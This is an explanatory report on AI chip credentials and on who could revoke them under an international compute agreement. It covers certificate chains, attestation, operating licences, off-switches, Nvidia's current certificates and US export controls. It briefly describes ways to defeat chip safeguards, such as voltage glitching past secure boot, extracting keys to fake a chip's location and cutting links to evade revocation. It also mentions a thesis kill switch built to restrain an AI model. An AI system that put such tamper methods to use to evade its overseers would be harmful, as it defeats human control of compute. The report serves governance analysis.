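# Who may revoke AI chip credentials under an international compute agreement

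## What are AI chip credentials, and why would a compute agreement rely on them?

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. A credential is a key, certificate or licence that lets outsiders check which chip they are dealing with, or whether it has permission to run. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states use such credentials to uphold international limits on AI computing ("compute" for short). A credential can no longer be trusted if a thief copies its key or an engineer finds a flaw in it, so someone needs the power to revoke it, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. Who should hold that power is mostly a political question, but answering it requires some understanding of what the keys do.

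### Keys, signatures and certificates

The company that designed a hypothetical chip, number 4471, is subject to the law of one country, the home state. The chip runs in a data centre in another, the host state, and the two governments do not trust each other much.

At the factory, chip 4471 received two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. The secret key (engineers more often say "private key") stays inside the chip and is called its device key. Anyone may have the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from it.

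To sign a message with its device key, the chip reduces the message to a short fingerprint, then combines the fingerprint with the secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can run a check that succeeds only if that secret key signed exactly that message. In *Digital Signatures*, the US standards institute NIST says a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody altered it afterwards.

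A thief who copies chip 4471's device key onto a laptop can produce signatures indistinguishable from the chip's own, because a signature does not show where the key was when someone used it. For example, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone cheating on a treaty could use an extracted key to fake the chip's location.

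Anyone can generate a public key and claim that it belongs to a particular chip. A certificate guards against false claims because it is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given chip or authority. *Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the manufacturer verifies that a processor is genuine, then signs the processor's public key with its own root key. Anyone who has the public half of the root key can check the signature. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets the common format for certificates on the internet, as well as a format for lists of revoked certificates.

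A careful maker rarely touches the root key, since every use exposes it a little. It keeps that key locked away and uses it to certify a handful of intermediate keys, each covering a product line, a factory or a batch of chips. For 4471 the chain looks like this:

- the root key signs a certificate for the intermediate key of 4471's batch;
- the intermediate key signs a certificate for 4471's device key;
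- the device key signs statements about 4471.

To check a statement, a person works up from the last line to the first, which is the root. The root has nothing above it, and people trust it because they obtained its public key separately, for instance directly from the maker.

Real designs often add another layer of keys at the bottom. *SoK* (2022), a survey of processors with protected areas for sensitive work, finds that most of the signature-based schemes it covers have a long-lived identity key used to certify one or more working keys, which the chip usually generates on demand. Here, "device key" can refer to both kinds.

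Someone who steals a device key can impersonate one chip, but someone who steals the intermediate key can issue credentials for any number of chips that never existed. Revoking the intermediate key also affects more chips than revoking a device key, because it invalidates the credentials of every genuine chip in chip 4471's batch along with the forgeries.

### Firmware and attestation

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and governs its basic functions. Many chips accept only firmware that carries the maker's signature, a safeguard called secure boot. *HYDRA* (2017) describes a typical version on a small commercial circuit board. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of its public key into memory that nobody can rewrite. At each start, the chip compares the public key attached to the firmware with that fingerprint, then uses the key to check the firmware's signature. Some chips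 also refuse any version older than a number held in secure memory, which stops an owner from returning to a release with a known security flaw. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe attackers who get past secure boot by swapping the firmware and then jolting the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature. On a device not protected against this attack, the jolt can make the check pass.

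Attestation is a chip's signed report of its identity and the firmware it runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, names the parties involved. The "attester", here chip 4471, produces and signs evidence about itself. A "verifier", perhaps a laboratory that both states accept, follows the certificates up to the root and compares the firmware with an approved version. The "relying party", say the home state's government, receives the result and decides whether to believe the chip's report. Attestation fails if somebody else has the device key. It also fails if the approved firmware has a flaw, because attestation identifies the code that is running without checking its quality.

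Much of the technology for chip credentials is already on the market. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip has factory-set keys, secure boot and attestation. Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers' data, and Ansari sees a substantial gap between them and a system that could withstand a government with physical access to the chip.

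### What a compute agreement would ask of states

Under a proposed international compute agreement, states would accept limits on large AI training runs and prove to one another that they are complying. Compute is the natural thing to limit because chips are physical objects. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that states can place checkable controls on chips far more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI.

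The most complete draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetical operations. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without either. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a looser scheme, a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would promise not to use their best chips for excessively risky training, and countries that didn't join would lose access to such chips.

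No agreement of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and the latest steps between Washington and Beijing are much smaller. In September, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported a channel for AI-related incidents. In November, the two governments reached an understanding that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The technology is not ready either. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, though they probably could after five years of serious effort.

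Inspectors can also check compliance without credentials, by counting chips and watching them, and Scher and colleagues would start that way. But a state may not want foreign inspectors near the machines that run its most sensitive models, and signed reports from the chips could reduce that intrusion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes fitting each AI chip with a small supervising processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. A data centre could then prove that a model took less than an agreed amount of training without revealing the exact figure. Other states could rely on that proof only if the keys used to sign it were secure.

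### Chips that report and chips that enforce

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, separate two kinds of agreement that such hardware could support.

In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report how they are used. If chip 4471 is used in a forbidden training run, it keeps computing, and the evidence is its signed record or the host state's failure to produce one. Other governments then punish the violation by other means, probably including ending their own compliance.

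In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules themselves. A chip would not run a training job over the limit, and it would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, had signed the update. No government could leave the agreement overnight, because none could rewrite the rules alone.

Aarne and Petrie lean towards reporting, provided it is enough to contain the danger. If one side cheats and the other finds out, the other can respond at once, so the cheat gains little. Under enforcement, a state that had secretly learned to break the chips' restrictions might escape them for some time while everyone else was still bound. They also acknowledge that enforcement would make a sudden collapse of the agreement less likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that reporting misses clusters a state never declares, whereas a chip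 that blocks forbidden work does so wherever it is, if nobody can tamper with it.

Either kind could also include operating licences, which are signed, time-limited permissions without which a chip stops or slows down. Aarne and Petrie treat a licence separately from a ruleset because it gives an authority discretion over particular users. The authority could refuse a licence to chip 4471 alone, whereas a rule about training size applies to every chip. That power is useful if 4471 has vanished from its data centre, but an authority could abuse it by refusing a licence to a chip that is still there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. By its count, four include kill-switches and three include licensing through firmware. Six of the eight include at least one of the two.

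If chips only report, revoking chip 4471's certificate makes its reports worthless and puts its owner under suspicion, but the chip still works. If chips enforce the agreement, revoking the certificate may turn the chip off.

### Four powers

Talk of who "controls" a chip tends to run together four different powers:

- Issuing credentials: certifying 4471's device key in the first place, or granting its operating licence.
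- Revoking credentials: declaring that certificate or licence invalid ahead of time.
- Signing firmware: approving the code that 4471 will accept.
- Deciding that a breach has occurred: judging that the host state, or someone in it, broke the agreement.

The first three need keys, while the fourth needs evidence and some procedure for weighing it. Whoever holds the fourth may have no technical means of acting on the verdict. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, a technical body can order a pause in a worrying training run, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. An agreement could combine this arrangement for judgement with almost any distribution of keys.

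Holding one of these powers can also give a party another. An issuer of short-lived licences can revoke a licence by not renewing it. The power to sign firmware is more serious. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates, so a party that can sign firmware alone may be able to change who holds the other powers.

A revocation does not always mean that someone broke the agreement. If criminals steal chip 4471's device key, its credential is compromised and should be revoked, though the host state may have done nothing wrong. Compromise here covers theft, copying, forgery and any flaw that makes a credential untrustworthy. A breach is a violation of the agreement, and a state can commit one using chips whose credentials are all valid.

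### The dilemma

Suppose a forger has obtained the intermediate key for 4471's batch and is using it to pass off hidden chips as declared ones. Each day of delay allows more unmonitored training, which is a good reason to let one authority cancel the key immediately. But an authority that can quickly cancel stolen credentials can also cancel a rival's valid ones. The signature on the order would be valid in both cases, because it shows only who signed the order, not why. If the home state holds this power, the host state risks losing its data centres during an unrelated dispute.

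Wrongful revocation is revocation for political or malicious reasons, without a real compromise or breach. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shut-off political, because it concentrates leverage in a way that many states will find unacceptable. Ansari adds that schemes to spread the authority over several jurisdictions exist as concepts, but that nobody has designed one in detail.

If several states must sign to revoke a credential, no single state can switch off a rival's chips. However, any state with a veto can block a justified revocation or delay it until it is too late, and that state may be the one benefiting from the forgery.

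## How does revoking a credential affect a chip?

Revoking a chip's credential has no effect until a person or a circuit checks whether the credential is still valid. That check may happen in a verifier's office or inside the chip.

Existing products and published proposals offer four ways to revoke a chip's credential. An issuer can announce that a certificate is invalid, refuse to renew an operating licence, cancel a firmware signing key inside the chip, or let a signed set of rules expire. The announcement only removes the chip's trusted status, while any of the other three methods can stop the chip from working.

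### Announcing that a certificate is invalid

Suppose a thief has copied chip 4471's device key. The maker, which issued the certificate for that key, adds the certificate's serial number to a list of revoked certificates, then signs and publishes the list. Alternatively, the maker runs an online service that returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for a given certificate. A verifier who receives a report from 4471 checks the signatures up to the root as usual and looks up the status of each certificate along the way. If any certificate is revoked, the verifier rejects the report, even though every signature is mathematically correct.

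Chip 4471 keeps working after its credential is revoked. Its device key can still sign, and its training run continues. When a certificate in a chip's certificate chain has been revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and obtain a replacement, but the user can ignore that advice. Any penalty comes from other parties. A cloud customer might move its data elsewhere, or another government might ask what the host state is doing with the chip.

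The penalty could be heavier if other chips did the checking. Petrie and Aarne sketch a protocol in which each chip, before joining a cluster, requests the other chips' public keys and permission to exchange data with them from an outside authority. If the authority left chip 4471 out of its responses, 4471 would still run, but only on its own, and a single chip is of little use for training a large model.

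The issuer can publish a revocation within minutes, but verifiers may not see it at once because a status answer stays valid for a set period. NVIDIA runs its own status service, and the sample answer in its *API Documentation* is valid for one day. Someone who saved a "good" answer just before the revocation could keep presenting it until it expired. A verifier can prevent this by sending a fresh random number that the answer has to repeat.

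An issuer can undo some forms of revocation but not others. The internet certificate standard by Cooper and colleagues lets an issuer put a certificate on hold and lift the hold later, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a warning message for certificates on hold. A hold suits a suspected theft that may be a false alarm. If the theft was real, reinstating the certificate would help the thief as much as the owner, so chip 4471 needs a new key. If the factory fixed the key permanently, the owner has to replace the chip.

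### Fail open and fail closed

A verifier in a data centre with no internet connection cannot query an online service. It can keep a local copy of the status data, an option that NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers for such sites, but the copy is only as recent as the last delivery. Eventually the verifier will have to assess a report from 4471 without knowing the current status of its certificate.

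A system fails open if it carries on when it cannot complete a check, and fails closed if it stops. Failing open lets anyone who can cut a cable evade revocation easily, since a revocation that never arrives has no effect. Failing closed means that a broken cable can disable many chips at once, because every chip whose status cannot be confirmed is treated as revoked. This is tolerable when it affects only reports, since some arrive late and the verifier requests them again, but if the chips themselves fail closed, the data centre stops.

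Most proposals for a remote off-switch contain no "off" command, because a chip that runs until it receives a stop signal will keep running if the signal never arrives, and its owner can block that signal. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that lapses unless somebody renews it. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

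### Refusing to renew an operating licence

The term "operating licence" comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report was mainly about smuggling. US export controls barred certain buyers from getting advanced AI chips, but some got them anyway, and the government could not control a chip after its sale. CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the firmware was up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip had a current licence from its maker or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from running. An owner who had bought the chip illegally, or who refused a legally required check on its use, would not get the licence renewed.

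The authority signs a short message that names chip 4471 and sets a limit, usually a date. The owner can deliver it to the chip over a network or on a memory stick, because the signature protects it either way. The chip checks the signature against a public key it holds, then compares the limit with a secure clock or a counter of its own operations. Once the limit passes, the chip stops or slows down. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its computing performance.

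The authority revokes a chip's licence by not renewing it, so the chip keeps working until its current licence expires. If chip 4471 received a three-month licence yesterday, a decision to cut it off today takes effect in almost three months. Daily licences would shorten the delay to a day, but they would burden operators, and an outage of more than a day at the licensing office would stop every chip that depends on it. For sites that don't allow any outward connection, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets licences in and physically prevents data from leaving.

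Some designs limit how much computation a chip may do instead of how long it may run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a licence that works like prepaid credit, measured in FLOP. This makes it harder to predict how long a chip will keep working after the authority refuses to renew its licence, because an owner who expects a refusal can leave chips idle and use the saved credit later. Petrie and Aarne see the same weakness in any chip that counts operations instead of reading a clock, and suggest that owners report their usage.

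The authority can easily reverse a refusal by signing a new licence. A refusal also works offline. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a chip can check its licence locally without a constant connection, and that the licence expires whether or not the chip is online.

Refusing a licence, unlike publishing a list, leaves no record. Suppose 4471 has gone missing and the home state assures other governments that it has cut the chip off. Petrie and colleagues note that it is simple to prove a licence exists by showing it, but technically much harder to prove that nobody issued one. The other governments would largely have to take the home state's word that nobody had secretly issued a licence.

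### Petrie's embedded off-switches

A single security module gives an attacker a single target. In September 2025, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed spreading the check over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks. Each block controls some simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as an addition or the routing of data, and each decides independently whether to perform it:

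1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it out to the authority, probably through the owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip and, if the signature is good, increases its allowance.
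5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops again.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The blocks hold only a public key, so they contain no secret for a thief to extract. Petrie estimates that each block needs under 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

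A chip loses any time left on its licence when it loses power. This works well against theft, because a chip that smugglers unplug and ship abroad will not work when it arrives. But a power cut also disables the chips in a legitimate data centre. The owner cannot store spare licences in advance, because the blocks generate new nonces after the power returns. Every restart therefore needs the authority's cooperation, even if the previous licence had days left. The data centre must also send out the nonces, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes, so a one-way data diode would not be enough.

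The authority's signing key becomes a serious hazard. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences, and nobody could replace the matching public key in chips already sold because it is part of the circuit. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to act together to use the key, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

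It is uncertain how well the design would hold up against a government. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as the "ambitious" case, and a host state under a compute agreement would be in that position. Petrie would mix several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that one secret breakthrough could not unlock the whole chip.

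### Cancelling a firmware key inside the chip

The stolen key might instead be the one the maker uses to sign 4471's firmware. With it, a thief could write firmware that ignores every rule in the agreement, and the chip would accept it as genuine. Telling verifiers about the theft does not prevent this, because 4471 checks the signature itself and will keep accepting the key until it receives notice that the key has been revoked.

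Chips can record a revocation in fuses, microscopic elements that an electric current changes permanently. If a signing key is stolen, the maker signs a clean release of the firmware with a spare key. The owner installs it and burns the fuse for the stolen key, after which the chip rejects anything that key signed. According to Intel's *AN 933* (2020), revocation on Intel's Stratix 10 programmable chips can cover start-up code and certificates that authorise commands to the chip, as well as firmware.

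Cancelling a key does not block an old, flawed release signed with a key that is still valid. Rollback protection does, through a minimum version number that some chips enforce. In NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting*, that number is stored in a fuse. Caliptra, an open design for the security core of data-centre chips from the industry group CHIPS Alliance, has fuses for both key cancellation and rollback protection. Another fuse turns rollback protection off, and only development and manufacturing devices should have it set, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*. An inspector would want to know whether that fuse is set in 4471.

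Revoking a key by burning a fuse is permanent, and a chip has a limited number of spare keys. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) describes a chip with room for three primary keys. The user can cancel two, but cancelling the third leaves the device unable to start. The chip also allows 255 cancellations of the secondary keys beneath the primary keys. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* explains that a chip with a fixed store of keys can fall back only on those the maker installed in advance. A maker could also stop a chip at its next start by cancelling a key and withholding the replacement firmware.

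Revoking a stolen key means getting the cancellation into the chip, which usually requires the owner's help. If the owner keeps the chip offline, it will go on accepting the stolen key indefinitely, so this method fails open.

There are two ways to put pressure on the owner. Some Nvidia systems have a separate security chip that provides signed measurements. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, these include a fingerprint of the key revocation fuses, so a verifier can see whether the owner has burned them. Petrie and Aarne would go further and have each operating licence state a minimum firmware version. A chip with older firmware would then stop working even if it received a new licence, so an owner who ignored the update could run the chip only until its current licence expired.

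### Letting a ruleset expire

If chips enforce the agreement themselves, their rules are part of firmware that several states have signed. Aarne and Petrie propose that every update include a time limit for its ruleset. Their main example is three months, with perhaps one month for the earliest versions, which are likely to need fixes. A clock on the device tracks the time, and if the owner has not installed a new ruleset when the limit is reached, the device locks down, whether it is online or offline.

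The deadline is meant to get everyone onto the current rules, but it also works as a revocation if the signing states don't approve another ruleset. The old rules remain in force until the deadline, when the home state's chips lock down along with the host state's. The states can later restore the chips by signing a new ruleset for owners to install.

That equal treatment holds only if no state has cheated. A state that had secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign a new ruleset, which would shut down every other state's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some fraction of the signing states extend the old ruleset if talks fail.

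Instead of locking down completely, a device could also fall back to a "baseline ruleset" that still allowed small clusters, or workloads that the authorities had already approved as safe. For example, a hospital could keep running an approved model while a laboratory training a new one had to stop. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open for as long as the chips lasted. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be too hard for early versions of the technology.

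### One chip, one factory or every chip

Revoking a key higher in the chain affects more chips. Suppose 4471's maker has sold 1,000,000 chips, 200,000 from each of five factories. Each factory has its own intermediate key, and 4471's "batch" is every chip from its factory.

| What the issuer revokes | Genuine chips affected (invented) | Forgeries shut out |
|---|---|---|
| 4471's device certificate | 1 | Copies of 4471 |
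| The factory's intermediate key | 200,000 | Every fake that a thief certified with that factory's key |
| The root key | 1,000,000 | Every fake under that root |

If a thief used the factory's key to certify 500 hidden chips, revoking the key would also affect the 200,000 genuine chips it certified, or 400 for every forged one. The effect on those chips depends on how the revocation is enforced. If verifiers only check a list of revoked credentials, the chips keep working but can no longer prove anything about themselves. If the authority renews licences only for chips with valid certificates, the chips stop working when their current licences expire.

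The maker may be able to limit the damage by certifying the genuine chips again under a new intermediate key, since the thief took the factory's key and not the device keys. To do this, the maker must be able to tell which chips are genuine. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of the chips' public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. They propose this for secure communication between chips, but the tables would also distinguish the 200,000 genuine chips from the 500 that aren't. Without such records, someone might have to inspect the chips one by one.

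A root key cannot be revoked the way other keys are, because no higher key exists to sign the order. Instead, every verifier has to remove the root from its own list of trusted keys and obtain a new one through a channel it trusts. Some chips check firmware against a fingerprint of the root key that was burned in at the factory. They cannot switch to a new root unless the maker included a spare.

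### What engineers have built

Chips on sale today ordinarily have status services, key fuses and rollback protection. A mild form of licensing is also in commercial use. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which lets customers activate features of certain processors after purchase. They estimate that firmware-based licensing for AI chips could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

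Licences that could withstand tampering by a determined owner are still at the design stage. In 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, September 2026) still described the CNAS licence as a proposal. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie's security blocks also exist only on paper, though Petrie expects them to need just standard circuit components.

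The closest thing to a working model is a kill switch described in a Princeton student thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote the switch in the code that engineers use to specify circuits and tested it on two designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. It accepted genuine commands and rejected replayed ones. But because its purpose is to restrain an AI model running on the chip, it acts only when it receives a stop command, which a hostile owner might block.

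An authority could in principle slow a suspect chip instead of stopping it. A related project, Ma and Forzani's *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), simulated an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran language models. Cutting one shared memory store to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% when the model was reading a prompt, but hardly at all when it was writing its answer. These controls exist only in simulation so far, and they depend on nobody being able to alter the hardware.

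Any of these designs would need help from AI chip makers, and Nvidia is publicly opposed. Its *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that kill switches create single points of failure and violate basic principles of cybersecurity. Even if Nvidia changed its mind, chips already in data centres would keep running for years with no licence to revoke.

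## Who can revoke AI chip credentials today?

AI chips now on the market do not need an operating licence, so the only revocable credentials are those that prove a chip's identity or verify its software. Nvidia issues these credentials for its own chips and can revoke them on its own. But Nvidia is subject to US law, and the US government recently showed that it can quickly change what a technology company offers and to whom.

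### Nvidia's certificates

Nvidia sells AI chips called GPUs (graphics processing units), along with the equipment that links them together in a rack. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* sets out the chain for one piece of that equipment, the switch tray, which keeps its device key in a small security chip called a TPM. From top to bottom, the chain consists of:

- a root key, the Nvidia Identity Root CA, which an internal Nvidia service stores and manages;
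- an intermediate key for this type of device, which Nvidia keeps at its headquarters;
- intermediate keys for the factories, with several for each factory;
- the device key, which stays in the TPM and signs the tray's attestation reports.

Everything a verifier relies on comes from Nvidia. The TPM's manufacturer certifies one other key in the tray, but that key can only decrypt, so it cannot sign a report.

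Each factory has several intermediate keys, so if one were stolen, NVIDIA would not have to revoke the credentials of everything the factory had made. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* shows a similar structure under a separate root, with one intermediate key for the switch tray of a particular rack system and four numbered keys beneath it. GPUs have their own certificate chains, and NVIDIA's checking software rejects any GPU that does not present exactly five certificates.

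The headquarters that holds the second key is in Santa Clara, California, where an American court could enforce an order against it but a host state's court could not.

Nvidia also decides whose certificates its equipment carries. The separate security chips in some of its systems have certificates under an Nvidia root, and NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* rules out any alternative. A host state therefore could not vouch for the equipment in its own data centres by installing its own certificates on these chips.

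Customers can get a second opinion on a chip's report from another company, such as Intel, whose verification service covers Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs. But only a certificate's issuer, or a service the issuer appoints, can sign a response on whether the certificate has been revoked, so customers cannot get an independent opinion on revocation. The sample response that Nvidia publishes is signed by a status service that Nvidia itself certified.

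Nvidia can also restrict who may query its status service. It announced that from 15 August 2025 the service would require an access key, which users obtain through an Nvidia cloud account. Isolated sites that want to keep a local copy of the status data need an agreement with Nvidia. Closing an account would not revoke any certificate, but a verifier that relied on that account and was set to reject chips whose status it could not check would soon reject every Nvidia chip it examined, including chip 4471, once its saved answers expired.

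### Grounds for revocation

Revoking 4471's certificate would not stop the GPU, and its owner could ignore the advice from NVIDIA to replace it.

Nvidia can also withdraw its approval of a version of the driver or start-up firmware. It publishes signed reference values, the measurements that a genuine version should produce. If Nvidia revokes a certificate behind those values, that version no longer passes attestation, and the user has to switch to one that does. This check also takes place outside the GPU, so an owner who never needs to pass attestation could ignore it.

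NVIDIA has a page where outsiders can report a compromise, but its technical pages on certificate status, errors and GPU claims do not specify who is entitled to a revocation, on what grounds, or how an owner could contest one. Such rules would normally be in an issuer's certificate policies, which NVIDIA lists on its device identity site.

Verifiers receive some explanation, since the claims that Nvidia defines for its attestation results include a reason for the revocation. The common internet standard for certificates has a fixed list of reasons, including a compromised key and "privilege withdrawn", which could cover almost any decision by the issuer. In either case, the verifier gets a code without any evidence. If Nvidia revoked 4471's certificate and cited a compromised key, the host state would have no way to confirm it.

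A revocation also depends on whoever runs the checks. In 2022, hackers leaked certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, and criminals used them to pass off malware as Nvidia's. Nvidia could not solve the problem alone because Windows did the checking. Tyson reports in *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* that users had to hope Microsoft would block the certificates through an update, though blocking them might also have stopped some older, genuine Nvidia drivers from working. Those certificates identified PC software, not AI chips, but if each state ran its own verifier under a compute agreement, each could similarly decide whether to honour a revocation that Nvidia had announced.

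### What the US government can require of Nvidia

The US government influences Nvidia mainly through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. An export licence is a government's permission to ship a product abroad. Unlike an operating licence, it is purely a legal document, and the chip does not check for it.

BIS can change these controls abruptly. In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for AMD's MI308 and Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion in one quarter for its H20 stock and commitments, and that AMD expected one of up to about $800 million. By early 2026, the policy had loosened. President Trump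 said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, and Newsday reported that the Commerce Department issued rules for those sales just over a month later.

A country's treatment can also depend on its wider relations with the United States. When BIS eased export controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, it cited the country's support for US security interests, including a US operation called Epic Fury.

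In November 2026, BIS turned to companies that rent remote access to restricted chips in third countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that the rules took effect on 19 November and apply to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying the chips. Nvidia has urged Congress to pass a law authorising the rules, which suggests that their present legal basis is open to challenge.

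All of these measures concern future sales, and a GPU already in a data centre keeps working whatever BIS decides. An order to the AI company Anthropic went further, because it took away something that was already available. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

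Anthropic could withdraw the models because customers reach them through a service it controls. Nvidia also controls its status service, so a similar order could probably make Nvidia list 4471's certificate as revoked. This would be a new use of export-control powers, and Nvidia might fight it in court. 4471 would keep computing even if Nvidia complied.

The result would be different if chips needed operating licences from Nvidia. Suppose each licence lasted seven days and the US government barred Nvidia from renewing any in the host state for 19 days. The first chips would stop almost at once and the last after a week, so every data centre that depended on those licences would be completely idle for at least 12 days.

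### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out GPUs to AI developers. The software lets an operator verify the location and identity of its GPUs, including for BIS audits. Martin reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to check in person that products are where they are allowed to be.

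Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That can distinguish Malaysia from China, but parts of Malaysia are much less than 20 miles from Singapore.

The operator installs a small program that sends data about its GPUs to Nvidia. Nvidia confirms that a GPU is genuine and unaltered using the same remote attestation service that looks up revoked certificates. If Nvidia revoked 4471's certificate, 4471 should therefore fail the integrity check in Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia requires its owner to use. The revocation is technically only an announcement, so 4471 would still compute, but its owner could lose business, depending on how Nvidia and BIS respond to failures.

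Nvidia described the software as optional when announcing it in December 2025, but made it compulsory within a year. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Nvidia imposed the wider requirement at the end of the month, as chief executive Jensen Huang prepared to face Congress over Chinese access to the company's chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Nvidia also created the post of compliance chief, who answers to both Huang and the board.

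Nvidia can impose such conditions because its customers want more chips. International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another compliance requirement. It also said it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs.

Nvidia said that its Fleet Intelligence software does not let the company or anyone else disable its chips, according to a CNBC report that Vietnam Star republished.

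### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking exported AI chips, either by location or through inventories. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The Act is not yet law, but it is likely to pass because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

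According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, written assurances from companies, or location signals from the chips. In the third method, a computer at a known location sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply could just mean that the network is busy.

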